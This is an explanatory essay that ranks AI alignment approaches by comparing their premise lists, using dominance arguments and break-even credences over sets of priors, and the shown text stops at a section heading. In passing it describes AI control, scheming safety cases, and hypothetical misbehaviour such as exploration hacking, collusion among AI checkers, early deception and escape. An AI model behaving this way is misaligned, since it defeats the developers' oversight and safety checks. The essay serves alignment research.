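# Ranking AI alignment approaches without agreed probabilities: dominance, sensitivity and break-even credences

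## What it means for one approach to win under every reasonable prior

An AI alignment approach is any method or research programme that aims to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm, such as training a system on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers disagree about which approaches deserve the most money and effort. Much of the disagreement arises because each approach works only if certain claims are true, and people give those claims very different probabilities. A table in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the probabilities of an AI catastrophe stated by the leaders of five large AI companies, which range from about 0% to 25%. If one of those leaders ranked the approaches using their own numbers, the other four would have little reason to accept the result.

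Some approaches can be ranked without agreed probabilities. Suppose one approach works whenever a certain claim is true, while a rival works only if that claim and a second one are both true. The first approach is then at least as likely to work, whatever probabilities someone assigns to the claims. This is the simplest case of an approach winning under every reasonable prior. Most pairs of approaches are not related this way, and for them it is useful to find how far someone's probabilities would have to move to change the ranking.

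### Three families of approaches

AI control aims to prevent serious harm even if an AI system is misaligned, meaning roughly that it acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats the AI as computer security staff would treat an untrusted insider: it restricts what the AI can access and monitors what it does. Arb Research characterise control as starting from the assumption that early transformative AI systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures. This assumption is a worst case to design for and doesn't have to be true. If the system turns out to be well behaved, the developers have only wasted some monitoring. However, control does need safeguards that hold against a system trying to get around them, which is harder to believe the further the system's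 abilities exceed those of its monitors.

Interpretability covers methods that read an AI system's internal workings to learn what it represents or intends. In one such method, representation engineering, researchers show a model material about a concept such as honesty and look for a direction in its neural network activity that tracks the concept. They can then strengthen or weaken activity along that direction to change how the model behaves. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this may fail if the behaviours that matter for safety have no stable internal representation. The main premise is therefore that such representations exist and that people can find them. Shah and colleagues use interpretability mostly to strengthen other safeguards, and a plan like that could probably still work if the premise were false.

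Scalable oversight is meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which has the same purpose, a weaker supervisor provides imperfect training examples, and the stronger model ends up performing better than its supervisor. Dung and Mai report that experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not all. Both methods rely on the premise that checking an answer is substantially easier than producing one. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations.

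### Premises, credences and priors

A premise is a claim about the world or AI systems that must be true for an approach to work. For example, debate has the premise that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. Dung and Mai instead write about failure modes, which they define as conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. A failure mode is roughly a premise being false, but the match isn't exact because a technique can get lucky and work in a failure mode.

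A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as 0.7 that debate's premise is true. A prior assigns a probability to every combination of true and false premises. Two premises have four combinations, and *n* premises have 2ⁿ.

The combinations matter because premises can be correlated, and a list of separate credences leaves this out. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail at once. With the same ten credences, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the techniques then add no protection.

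A set of priors, or credal set, contains every prior that a comparison treats as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as a committee in which each member holds one complete and precise prior. The set could be as small as the two priors of two researchers who disagree, or it could include every prior that gives debate's premise a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Surveys of expert disagreement are one way to choose which priors to include.

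Expected value is what connects a prior to a ranking. Each combination of premises gets a value for how well the approach does there, and the expected value is the average of those values, weighted by the prior:

EV(approach) = Σ p(combination) × value(approach in that combination)

An approach worth 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, with a 0.7 probability of working, has an expected value of 0.7.

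### A worked example with three approaches

Suppose approach A needs premise X, approach B needs both X and Y, and approach C needs Z. To keep things simple, assume that each approach works exactly when all its premises are true, that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that all three cost the same. Real approaches rarely fit this so neatly. There are eight combinations:

| X | Y | Z | A | B | C |
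|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | works | works | works |
| true | true | false | works | works | fails |
| true | false | true | works | fails | works |
| true | false | false | works | fails | fails |
| false | true | true | fails | fails | works |
| false | true | false | fails | fails | fails |
| false | false | true | fails | fails | works |
| false | false | false | fails | fails | fails |

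B never works in a row where A fails. A also works in two rows where B fails, the ones with X true and Y false. The difference in expected value is therefore

EV(A) − EV(B) = p(X) − p(X and Y) = p(X and not Y),

and since this is a probability it can't be negative. Nobody has to know how X and Y depend on each other. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in X and 0.7 in Y could put the probability of both anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, depending on how far they think the two go together, and even the top of that range is below 0.8.

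Neither A nor C dominates the other, because each works in two rows where the other fails. The difference between their probabilities of success is p(X) − p(Z), which can be positive or negative.

Suppose there are two researchers, Ines and Tom. Ines gives X a credence of 0.8, X and Y together 0.6, and Z 0.4. Tom gives them 0.3, 0.15 and 0.6.

| Expected value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
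| Tom | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Ines ranks them A, B, C and Tom ranks them C, A, B. They agree on one thing, that A beats B.

Approaches have to be compared prior by prior, because their ranges of expected value can overlap even when one wins under every prior. Across the two researchers, A's expected value runs from 0.30 to 0.80 and B's from 0.15 to 0.60. The ranges overlap because Tom's view of A is being compared with Ines's view of B, and neither researcher holds both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a coin of unknown bias. The probability of heads on the first toss could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses, but under every prior, heads on the first toss is at least as likely as heads on both.

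### Dominance and partial orders

One approach dominates another when it does at least as well under every prior in the set and better under at least one. A dominates B for Ines and Tom, and would still dominate B if a thousand more researchers joined them. The one exception is that if everyone in the set were certain that X can't be true without Y, A and B would tie under every prior and neither would dominate. When one approach dominates another because its premises are a strict subset of the other's, this is called subset dominance.

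Subset dominance is closely related to state-wise dominance, an older idea in decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines state-wise dominance as being better in every possible state of the world. A meets a slightly weaker version of that test against B, since it is at least as good in all eight rows and better in two. One approach can also dominate another over a set of priors when it fails every version of the row-by-row test. For example, if every prior in the set had X at 0.6 or above and Z at 0.5 or below, A would also dominate C, even though only C works in two of the rows. That result would depend on which priors are in the set, and adding Tom's would undo it.

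Two approaches are incomparable when each does better under some prior in the set. When the set includes both Ines's and Tom's priors, C is incomparable with both A and B. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. A ranks above B because it does better under every prior in the set. A reader choosing one approach can therefore rule out B, but the ranking doesn't determine whether to choose A or C.

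Standard expected utility theory does not allow such a gap, because its completeness axiom requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Incomparability also differs from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. But if A's value rises by 0.01 in every row, Tom still prefers C by 0.29, so A and C remain incomparable.

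### Why an ordering should survive disagreement

Averaging everyone's probabilities and ranking the approaches by the result always produces a full ranking. With equal weight on Ines and Tom, A scores 0.55, C 0.50 and B about 0.38. But A loses its lead over C if Tom gets more than about 57% of the weight. People who couldn't agree on the premises would have to agree on how much each other's opinions count, which doesn't seem any easier.

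Averaging can also introduce beliefs that nobody holds. The *Imprecise Probabilities* entry gives an example in which two people think X and Y are independent. One gives each claim a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. In the averaged prior, each claim has a probability of 1/2, but the probability that both are true is 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence would imply. An approach like B, which needs both claims, would be rated higher because of a correlation that both people reject.

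Keeping the priors separate avoids this and preserves unanimous judgements, because A ranks above B whenever A has the higher expected value under every prior in the set. But there may be few unanimous judgements to preserve. The method also handles only disagreement about facts. Two people who value the outcomes differently could share a prior and still rank the approaches in opposite ways.

Experts broadly agree on some priorities, but they tend not to rank them. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and their priorities include alignment and control methods that remain effective against systems that resist oversight. A funder with money for one more project still has to decide which to back. The usual practice of combining several safeguards also requires someone to choose which one to develop next.

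### From a table of assumptions to a procedure

The idea of comparing approaches by their premises began informally in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research is first discussed. The comment responded to a post arguing that formal proofs are a poor foundation for an alignment strategy. The commenter first wondered whether a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments) could hold the assumptions behind all the current proposals, then suggested a simpler table with approaches as rows and their necessary assumptions as columns. Approaches would be ranked by how well grounded their assumptions were in aggregate, and researchers would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-grounded ones. The researcher Gordon Worley has ranked approaches in a related way, by their risk of being wrongly judged safe.

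The post's author replied that much of the work in this field is implicit, and that formal methods do not check the assumptions people put into them. That objection applies to the plain table too, because an assumption nobody has noticed has no column. Comparing how well grounded assumptions are "in aggregate" is also a problem, because somebody has to score each one, and the scores bring back the disagreement the table was meant to avoid. With dominance, a reader can still draw the conclusions from the table that don't depend on the scores.

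The procedure starts by writing each approach as a list of premises and checking for subset dominance, which needs no probabilities. For the remaining pairs, someone has to decide which priors count as reasonable and test whether either approach dominates over that set, using formal decision rules where simple comparison isn't enough. If a pair is still incomparable, the next step is to find the break-even credence, the credence in a premise at which the two approaches are equally good. For Tom, who gives Z 0.6, A and C break even when X also reaches 0.6, so he would have to double his credence in X before switching to A. Evidence about the premise may then show which side of the break-even point is easier to defend. If it doesn't, the choice needs a further rule, such as preferring the approach whose worst case is least bad.

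## Writing each approach as a list of premises

Researchers rarely publish their approaches as lists of premises, so someone has to compile the lists from papers. Two careful people can get different lists from the same paper, and some of those differences would change which approach looks better. It therefore helps to follow the same steps for every approach and to write down each choice.

### What counts as success, and compared with what

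Listing an approach's premises requires first defining what it means for the approach to work. This definition, called the success event, specifies which harm the approach has to prevent, over what period, and how capable the AI systems are. Every approach in the comparison has to use the same success event. If one list is about stopping a system from sabotaging research for a year and another is about preventing human extinction this century, the second list may be longer only because its goal is harder.

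Developers sometimes leave parts of the success event undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while hiding this from its developers. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or how long the argument would stay valid.

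*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is much easier to use. It requires the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to stay below one in ten million. The argument expires, and the developer must write a new one, once the system has improved by more than a year's expected progress in prompting and surrounding software.

The definition of the success event should state whether the AI has to be useful. If success only means avoiding harm, a company's plan to never switch on its AI needs almost no premises. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, rejects this "do nothing" option because it leaves the risk from everyone else's AI unchanged.

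The compiler also needs to state the baseline each approach is compared with. Self-driving cars, for example, are commonly expected to be at least as safe as a human driver. For alignment approaches, a reasonable baseline is the same AI system doing the same work with the safeguards its developer already uses. Without a common baseline, one approach might get credit for security measures the developer would have had anyway.

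### Taking the premises from a full argument

Short descriptions of an approach leave out most of its premises, so the best source is the fullest argument its supporters have made. This is often a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer breaks that claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, and lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the argument. If an approach has no safety case, the compiler can start one by taking a deployment setting and a method and asking what else would have to be true, as Jacob Pfau suggests in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*.

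The UK AI Security Institute has published an unusually detailed argument of this kind for debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research. One copy works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours at a time, replacing one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument has four key claims:

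1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

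Each of these claims depends on further assumptions. Claim 1 requires that the debaters have tried all the strategies that would earn them much more reward. This could fail through exploration hacking, where a system avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, both debaters might hide a kind of flaw from people by never mentioning it. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.

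Claim 2 requires good human input. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic mistakes, such as a shared bias that makes certain false arguments persuasive, won't. The company would also use a model to simulate the judges, and the simulation must not add systematic errors.

Claim 2 also requires debate to handle obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a very large number is prime. They divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. A quick test can show the opponent that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take longer than the age of the universe. In the original version of debate, the opponent has to pick the range that contains a factor and will usually pick wrongly.

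*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to avoid this. One debater, the prover, splits the question into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover earns rewards by picking out a wrong probability and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. If nobody knows where the flaw is, the estimator can put a little doubt on every subclaim, which leaves the prover no way to earn a reward.

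These rules introduce the stability assumption, that small errors about the subclaims don't have large effects on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being misjudged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. Overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A proof that splits into 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, because if each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the proof always contains an error.

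Claim 4 assumes that sabotage takes many bad actions and that the system can't get that many past the checks in one run. Buhl, commenting online as Marie_DB, later agreed with a critic that this is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence box for stability is also empty, and Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques. It is still more useful as a source of premises than a confident summary would be, because its gaps are marked.

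Following the four key claims down to the lowest level gives 17 premises:

| Key claim | Lowest-level premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Training reached equilibrium | Efficient models that play at equilibrium exist; training has converged; training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time; exploration hacking is the main way to miss it; exploration hacking hasn't happened |
| 2. Equilibrium means few errors | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument; arguments of this form lead to the truth; human judges have limited systematic error; simulated judges copy them closely; answers are stable; there are no other major problems |
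| 3. Errors stay rare | Training during deployment keeps the error rate down |
| 4. Rare errors are tolerable | The listed routes to harm are complete; the system can't smuggle out malicious code; it can't escape; sabotage takes many bad actions; the system can't take that many in one run |

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

A safety case is meant to show that the system is safe if all the claims are true, but the system could still be safe if one of them is false. The compiler therefore has to check, for each claim, whether the approach could still succeed if that claim were false and the rest were true. The claim is a necessary premise if the approach couldn't succeed without it. Otherwise, it may still be a helpful premise because it makes success more likely. A premise is sufficient if its truth alone is enough for success, which is rare.

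These labels matter when comparing two lists. In the earlier example, A needed X and B needed both X and Y. We can conclude that A works whenever B does only if X is sufficient for A and necessary for B. If B could work without X, there may be cases where B succeeds and A fails, however short A's list is.

The stability assumption shows how a label can depend on the success event. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average even when stability fails. But without stability, the prover can also lose with a correct argument, so the company doesn't get an answer it can use. Stability is therefore unnecessary if success means only avoiding harm, but debate needs it for a large share of the questions if success also requires useful research.

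The compiler can also easily copy a premise from a theorem in a much stronger form than the approach needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium if the fraction of questions without a stable argument is at most ε/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is how many times the debaters split the question. (ε here is a free parameter, not the error rate in the safety case.) With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and a target of 95% correct answers, at most one question in 25,600 can lack a stable argument. The proof requires this, but debate might work well in practice even if far more questions lack one. The compiler should mark the strict version as part of a sufficient condition and look for a weaker version that is necessary.

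A premise's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. Someone who copied "arguments are stable" from the earlier version would be relying on the old definition, so it helps to record the definition and the date with the premise.

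Claims that something is necessary deserve particular suspicion. DeepMind's argument relied on the claim that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Because both were accidents, they don't show how well a scheming AI would do, but they show that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change. Only the CrowdStrike outage, which cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, passes Barrett and colleagues' own $1 billion threshold.

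### Alternatives and duplicates

Some approaches need only one of two premises to be true. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either sufficient stealth or sufficient situational awareness, and on its reasoning either lack would have been enough. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives the lack of stealth a credence of 0.7 and the lack of awareness 0.3, and treats them as independent. The probability of at least one is then 0.79. Listing them as two separate requirements would instead give 0.21, the probability of both.

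Barrett and colleagues count the either/or structure among the ways that DeepMind's argument departs from the standard notation for safety cases. That may be a fair complaint about a safety case, where reviewers want to know which claim the argument relies on. But a premise list has to keep the "or", because without it the approach seems to need more than it does. The premise list for debate needs an "or" too. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for ruling out exploration hacking, including interpretability and further training of one debater against a fixed opponent. Debate needs some combination of these ideas to work, so it could still succeed if any one of them failed.

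Duplicates occur when different approaches rely on the same thing under different names. Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals, which is probably the closest precedent for this kind of table, has many. Hubinger assessed each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if the AI pursued the goal it was trained on, and inner alignment is whether training would produce an AI with that goal. Training competitiveness is whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, and performance competitiveness is whether the resulting AI could do the work people want from advanced AI.

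Two of the proposals start with imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult a copy of the model. One adds occasional inspections for deception, and the other trains the model continuously to pass the inspections. For outer alignment, both need the premise that a huge tree of people consulting one another would give safe answers. A compiler should write that premise once and enter it in both lists. For inner alignment, the first proposal assumes that inspections will catch deception before the model learns to hide it, while the second assumes that continuous training won't teach the model to pass inspections without being safe. Neither list therefore contains the other.

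Hubinger made these comparisons in prose, without probabilities, an overall ranking or a common list of premises. The post covers only proposals for building advanced AI with machine learning, which leaves out options such as global agreements not to build advanced AI. Hubinger also warns that the descriptions are personal versions that the original proponents might not endorse. The four criteria make the proposals easier to compare, but each criterion covers many premises, so two proposals could both look doubtful on inner alignment for unrelated reasons.

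### How finely to cut an argument

The debate argument has four premises if the list stops at the key claims and 17 if it goes down to the lowest-level claims. Counting every numbered claim, including the intermediate ones, gives 27. Treating the absence of each of the argument's 12 defeaters as a further premise would bring the lowest-level list to 29. Safety cases for ordinary engineering can be much longer. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a 317-element case for a car's adaptive cruise control and a 506-element case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

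The number of premises is a very poor indicator of how likely an approach is to work, because the same argument can be divided more or less finely, but it can still mislead people. Suppose a reader gives every premise in the argument for debate a credence of 0.9 and treats them all as independent. Debate then has a 66% chance of success if the argument is written as four premises, but only 17% if it is written as 17. To stay consistent, the reader would have to raise their average credence to about 0.975 for the longer list, and people probably don't adjust that carefully. This lets critics make an approach look hopeless by splitting its premises, or supporters make it look simple by merging them.

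Checking whether one list contains another is harder to manipulate than counting premises. If approach A needs premise X, and approach B needs both X and Y, a critic of A can split X into three parts so that A has three premises and B has two. But B also needs X, so the same split has to apply there, which gives B four premises and leaves A's list contained in B's. The critic could hide this only by splitting X in one list and not the other, which a reader can spot by comparing the two.

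Wording can still cause trouble when premises are similar but not identical. Training AI on people's ratings requires people to judge whole answers well, while in debate the judge may only have to assess one small subclaim at the end. A compiler who writes "human judgement is reliable" for both approaches treats a demanding premise and a more modest one as the same. It is better to write two premises and keep the connection between them by noting that judging subclaims is probably easier, if the compiler believes that.

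Compilers therefore need a rule for when to stop splitting premises. A premise is worth splitting if one of the approaches needs only part of it, or if different evidence bears on the different parts. For example, "good human input" contains one premise about human judges and another about the model that simulates them. A version of debate that used only real judges would need the first and not the second, although it would also need enough of the judges' time. The list shows this difference only if the two premises are separate. Where neither condition applies, further splitting only makes the list longer. Dung and Mai's table of failure modes is much coarser than 17 premises per approach, and that coarser level of detail suits a comparison of several techniques.

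### Criticism from safety engineers

Premise lists inherit the weaknesses of the safety cases they come from. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. They mainly object that these arguments focus on the moment of deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout design and development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the case. Feakins and colleagues think an AI safety case should similarly start before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

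Feakins and colleagues also object to how researchers define harm. Some count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and the paper asks whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. They find mistakes in notation too, such as linking a claim about cyberattacks directly to its evidence without arguing why the evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

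The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise don't seem to have replied directly, but Buhl and colleagues had already answered part of the complaint in 2024. They described a safety case as a living document that developers should begin during system design and keep updating after deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief. The debate argument also does better than most on this point, since its first two key claims are about training. It does worse on harm, because Buhl and colleagues refer to "unacceptable outcomes" without giving a threshold.

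The useful part of the criticism is that arguments about deployment tend to leave out the organisation. The debate argument works only if the company keeps the datacentre offline and resets it after each run. Buhl and colleagues mention failure to do this as a defeater and suggest regular external checks, but the requirement isn't one of the 17 premises. AI control probably depends on such discipline at least as much, since staff have to keep most of its safeguards running. Whoever compiles the premises should add ones about the organisation, even when an approach's supporters haven't.

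### Signs of a bad list

Some premises come close to restating success. The clearest example is "the system is aligned," which could be the only premise on a list. "Exploration hacking hasn't happened" is harder to notice, but if it means that training would bring out anything the system knows that people could check, it assumes away much of the alignment problem. A narrower version, which a developer could at least try to test, is that the debaters aren't giving up much reward by avoiding certain strategies. A good check is to ask what someone could observe, short of the approach succeeding or failing, that would change their credence in the premise.

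Lists can also mislead when approaches share a premise that only one list mentions. Suppose debate's list includes "staff follow the deployment rules" and control's doesn't, because control's supporters took it for granted. Control then appears to need less than it does. To catch this, whoever compiles the lists can check whether the other approaches also need each listed premise. A premise that every approach needs doesn't affect whether one list is a subset of another, but it should stay in because it affects how likely each approach is to work. If a premise's probability depends on which approach the developer chooses, the lists should note that too.

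Unequal scrutiny is probably the hardest problem to fix. Debate's supporters have published 27 claims and 12 defeaters, while the supporters of a newer idea may have written two paragraphs. The review of DeepMind's argument took six people about four person-months in total, and it found concerns missing from the original. A review that thorough would probably add premises to any approach's list, so a short list may only mean that nobody has examined the approach closely. The compiler can reduce this bias by spending similar time on each approach, recording how much, and asking a critic of each one to add to its list. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down the reasons for including or dismissing each objection, which would let a later reader check whether one approach was judged more leniently than another.

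AI tools can quickly produce long premise lists for every approach, which could make the lists similar in length even if some approaches had been examined less carefully. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent when nobody involved understands the argument. They suggest checking whether the argument is coherent, whether it rests on evidence, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth for the decision at hand, and whether it agrees with outside sources. They also suggest that the decision-maker explain the argument, predict what follows from it and challenge it. Whoever compiles a premise list could test their understanding in the same way, by explaining how the approach would fail if each premise were false.

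## Testing whether one premise list is a strict subset of another

The simplest way to compare two approaches is to check whether one's premise list contains the other's. In the earlier example, A needed X and B needed both X and Y, so A was at least as likely to work as B under any prior. The same holds for lists of any length when A's list is a strict subset of B's. If neither list contains the other, some priors favour A and others favour B. Both results have short proofs, which assume that an approach works exactly when all its premises are true, though real approaches only approximate this.

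### The subset theorem

Let W be the event that all of A's premises are true, so A works exactly when W happens. B needs the same premises plus at least one more. Let E be the event that all of B's extra premises are true, so B works exactly when W and E both happen.

The cases where A works divide into those where E is true and those where it's false. B works in all of the former and in no other cases. Writing P(A) and P(B) for the probabilities that A and B work,

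P(A) = P(W and E) + P(W and not E)

P(B) = P(W and E)

and subtracting gives

P(A) − P(B) = P(W and not E) ≥ 0.

A's probability of working exceeds B's by the probability that A's premises all hold while at least one of B's extra premises fails. A probability can't be negative, so B can't be more likely to work than A. The proof doesn't require multiplying credences, so the premises don't need to be independent.

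Dependence between the premises affects only the size of the gap. B's probability of working is P(A) multiplied by the probability of E given W. Suppose a reader gives A a 0.6 chance of working. If they think the extra premises hold in 75% of the cases where A's premises hold, B has a 0.45 chance. If they think the premises nearly always hold together and raise that figure to 98%, B has a 0.588 chance.

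A's advantage over B also can't be larger than the probability that at least one of B's extra premises is false, so someone who is 99% sure that all of them are true should expect an advantage of at most one percentage point. A still dominates B, but a small difference in cost could easily matter more.

### The converse

If neither list contains the other, A needs some premise *a* that B doesn't, and B needs some premise *b* that A doesn't. Under a prior that assigns probability 0 to *b* and 1 to every other premise, A is certain to work and B is certain to fail. Under a prior that assigns probability 0 to *a* and 1 to every other premise, B is certain to work and A is certain to fail. So no ranking of A and B holds under every prior.

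Nobody would hold such extreme priors, but the argument also works with milder ones. If a prior gives probability 0.9 to the combination where only *b* is false, then however it spreads the other 0.1, A works with probability at least 0.9 and B with probability at most 0.1. This doesn't show that such a prior is reasonable, and a narrower set of priors may still rank the two approaches.

The converse requires the combination to be possible. Suppose that anyone who can judge whole answers, as training on people's ratings requires, can also judge the small subclaims in a debate. Then no coherent prior can give any probability to the ratings premise being true and the debate premise false. A mechanical comparison would miss this connection because the two premises look unrelated. Adding everything that each list's premises imply before comparing the lists fixes this.

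If two approaches have the same premise list, they tie under every prior. The subset test can therefore end in a ranking, a tie or incomparability.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The table in Dung and Mai is convenient for trying this test. It records which of seven failure modes each of seven techniques has. For each failure mode a technique has, its premise list includes the premise that the failure mode is absent. The theorem requires that a technique be certain to fail whenever one of its failure modes occurs, which is stricter than Dung and Mai's definition.

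Representation engineering, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation appeared earlier. The other four techniques are:

- RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its outputs.
- RLAIF, which replaces some or all of those ratings with an AI's, guided by a written set of principles.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.
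- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a new AI to match the combined result, and repeats the process.

The failure modes are:

- Safety tax: safety costs so much, in money or performance, that developers can't or won't pay for it. Dung and Mai give the example of only building AI as capable as that of 2010, which would be harmless but which many developers would have strong reasons to ignore.
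- Capability growth: systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: systems begin pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that should be checking one another work together to defeat the checks.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
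- Hard evaluation: checking a piece of work isn't substantially easier than producing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a system behaves well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere.

In the table below, "risk" means that the technique has the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
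|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | safe | risk | risk | safe | risk | risk | risk |
| RLAIF | safe | risk | risk | risk | risk | risk | risk |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | risk | risk | risk | risk | risk | risk |
| Debate | unclear | risk | safe | risk | risk | risk | risk |
| Representation engineering | safe | safe | risk | safe | safe | safe | risk |
| Scientist AI | risk | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
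| Iterated amplification | risk | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | risk |

Dung and Mai give a reason for each cell. RLHF is safe from collusion because the ratings come from people. Representation engineering is safe from capability growth because Dung and Mai expect it to find the circuits behind a behaviour however capable the system is. But developers apply it after a model has gained its abilities, so a model that was already deceptive might be able to trick it. Scientist AI is safe from deception because, in their view, deceiving people about one's goals requires having goals to pursue.

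### The partial order

Representation engineering has two failure modes, early deception and dangerous generalisation. RLHF has both and three more, so representation engineering dominates it. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have all of RLHF's failure modes plus collusion, so RLHF dominates them both, and they tie with each other. Representation engineering also dominates them, because they share both of its failure modes and have others.

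Seven failure modes, each present or absent, give 128 combinations. Representation engineering works in 32 of them, RLHF in four, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation in the same two. Each smaller group lies inside the larger ones, so no prior can change the order. The counts don't measure how likely each technique is to work, since one combination could be far more probable than another.

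There are 21 pairs in total:

| Result | Pairs | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly ordered | 5 | Representation engineering over RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong; RLHF over RLAIF and weak-to-strong |
| Tied | 1 | RLAIF and weak-to-strong |
| Depends on an unclear cell | 5 | Debate with RLAIF, weak-to-strong, Scientist AI and iterated amplification; Scientist AI with iterated amplification |
| Incomparable | 10 | All the others |

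Four of the five unsettled pairs depend on debate's safety tax. Debate is expensive because several AIs argue over many rounds and a person picks the winner, but developers might make it affordable by replacing most of the human judges with AI models. If it is affordable, debate dominates RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. Otherwise, it is incomparable with those two, and Scientist AI and iterated amplification both dominate it. The fifth pair is Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Scientist AI dominates if it turns out to be safe from both capability growth and collusion, and otherwise the two are incomparable.

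Five ordered pairs is about what chance would produce. One list fits inside another if no column is "risk" for the first and "safe" for the second, and if the columns were filled in by coin flips, each column would have a 3/4 chance of meeting that condition. The expected number of strictly ordered pairs in a random table of this size is 21 × 2 × ((3/4)⁷ − (1/2)⁷), or about 5.3. With 17 columns it would be about 0.3. This doesn't make the five orderings wrong, but their number is no sign that the table reflects a natural ranking. The calculation also suggests that adding more failure modes would leave fewer pairs ordered, unless the new ones followed the same pattern as the old.

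### Comparison with a simple count

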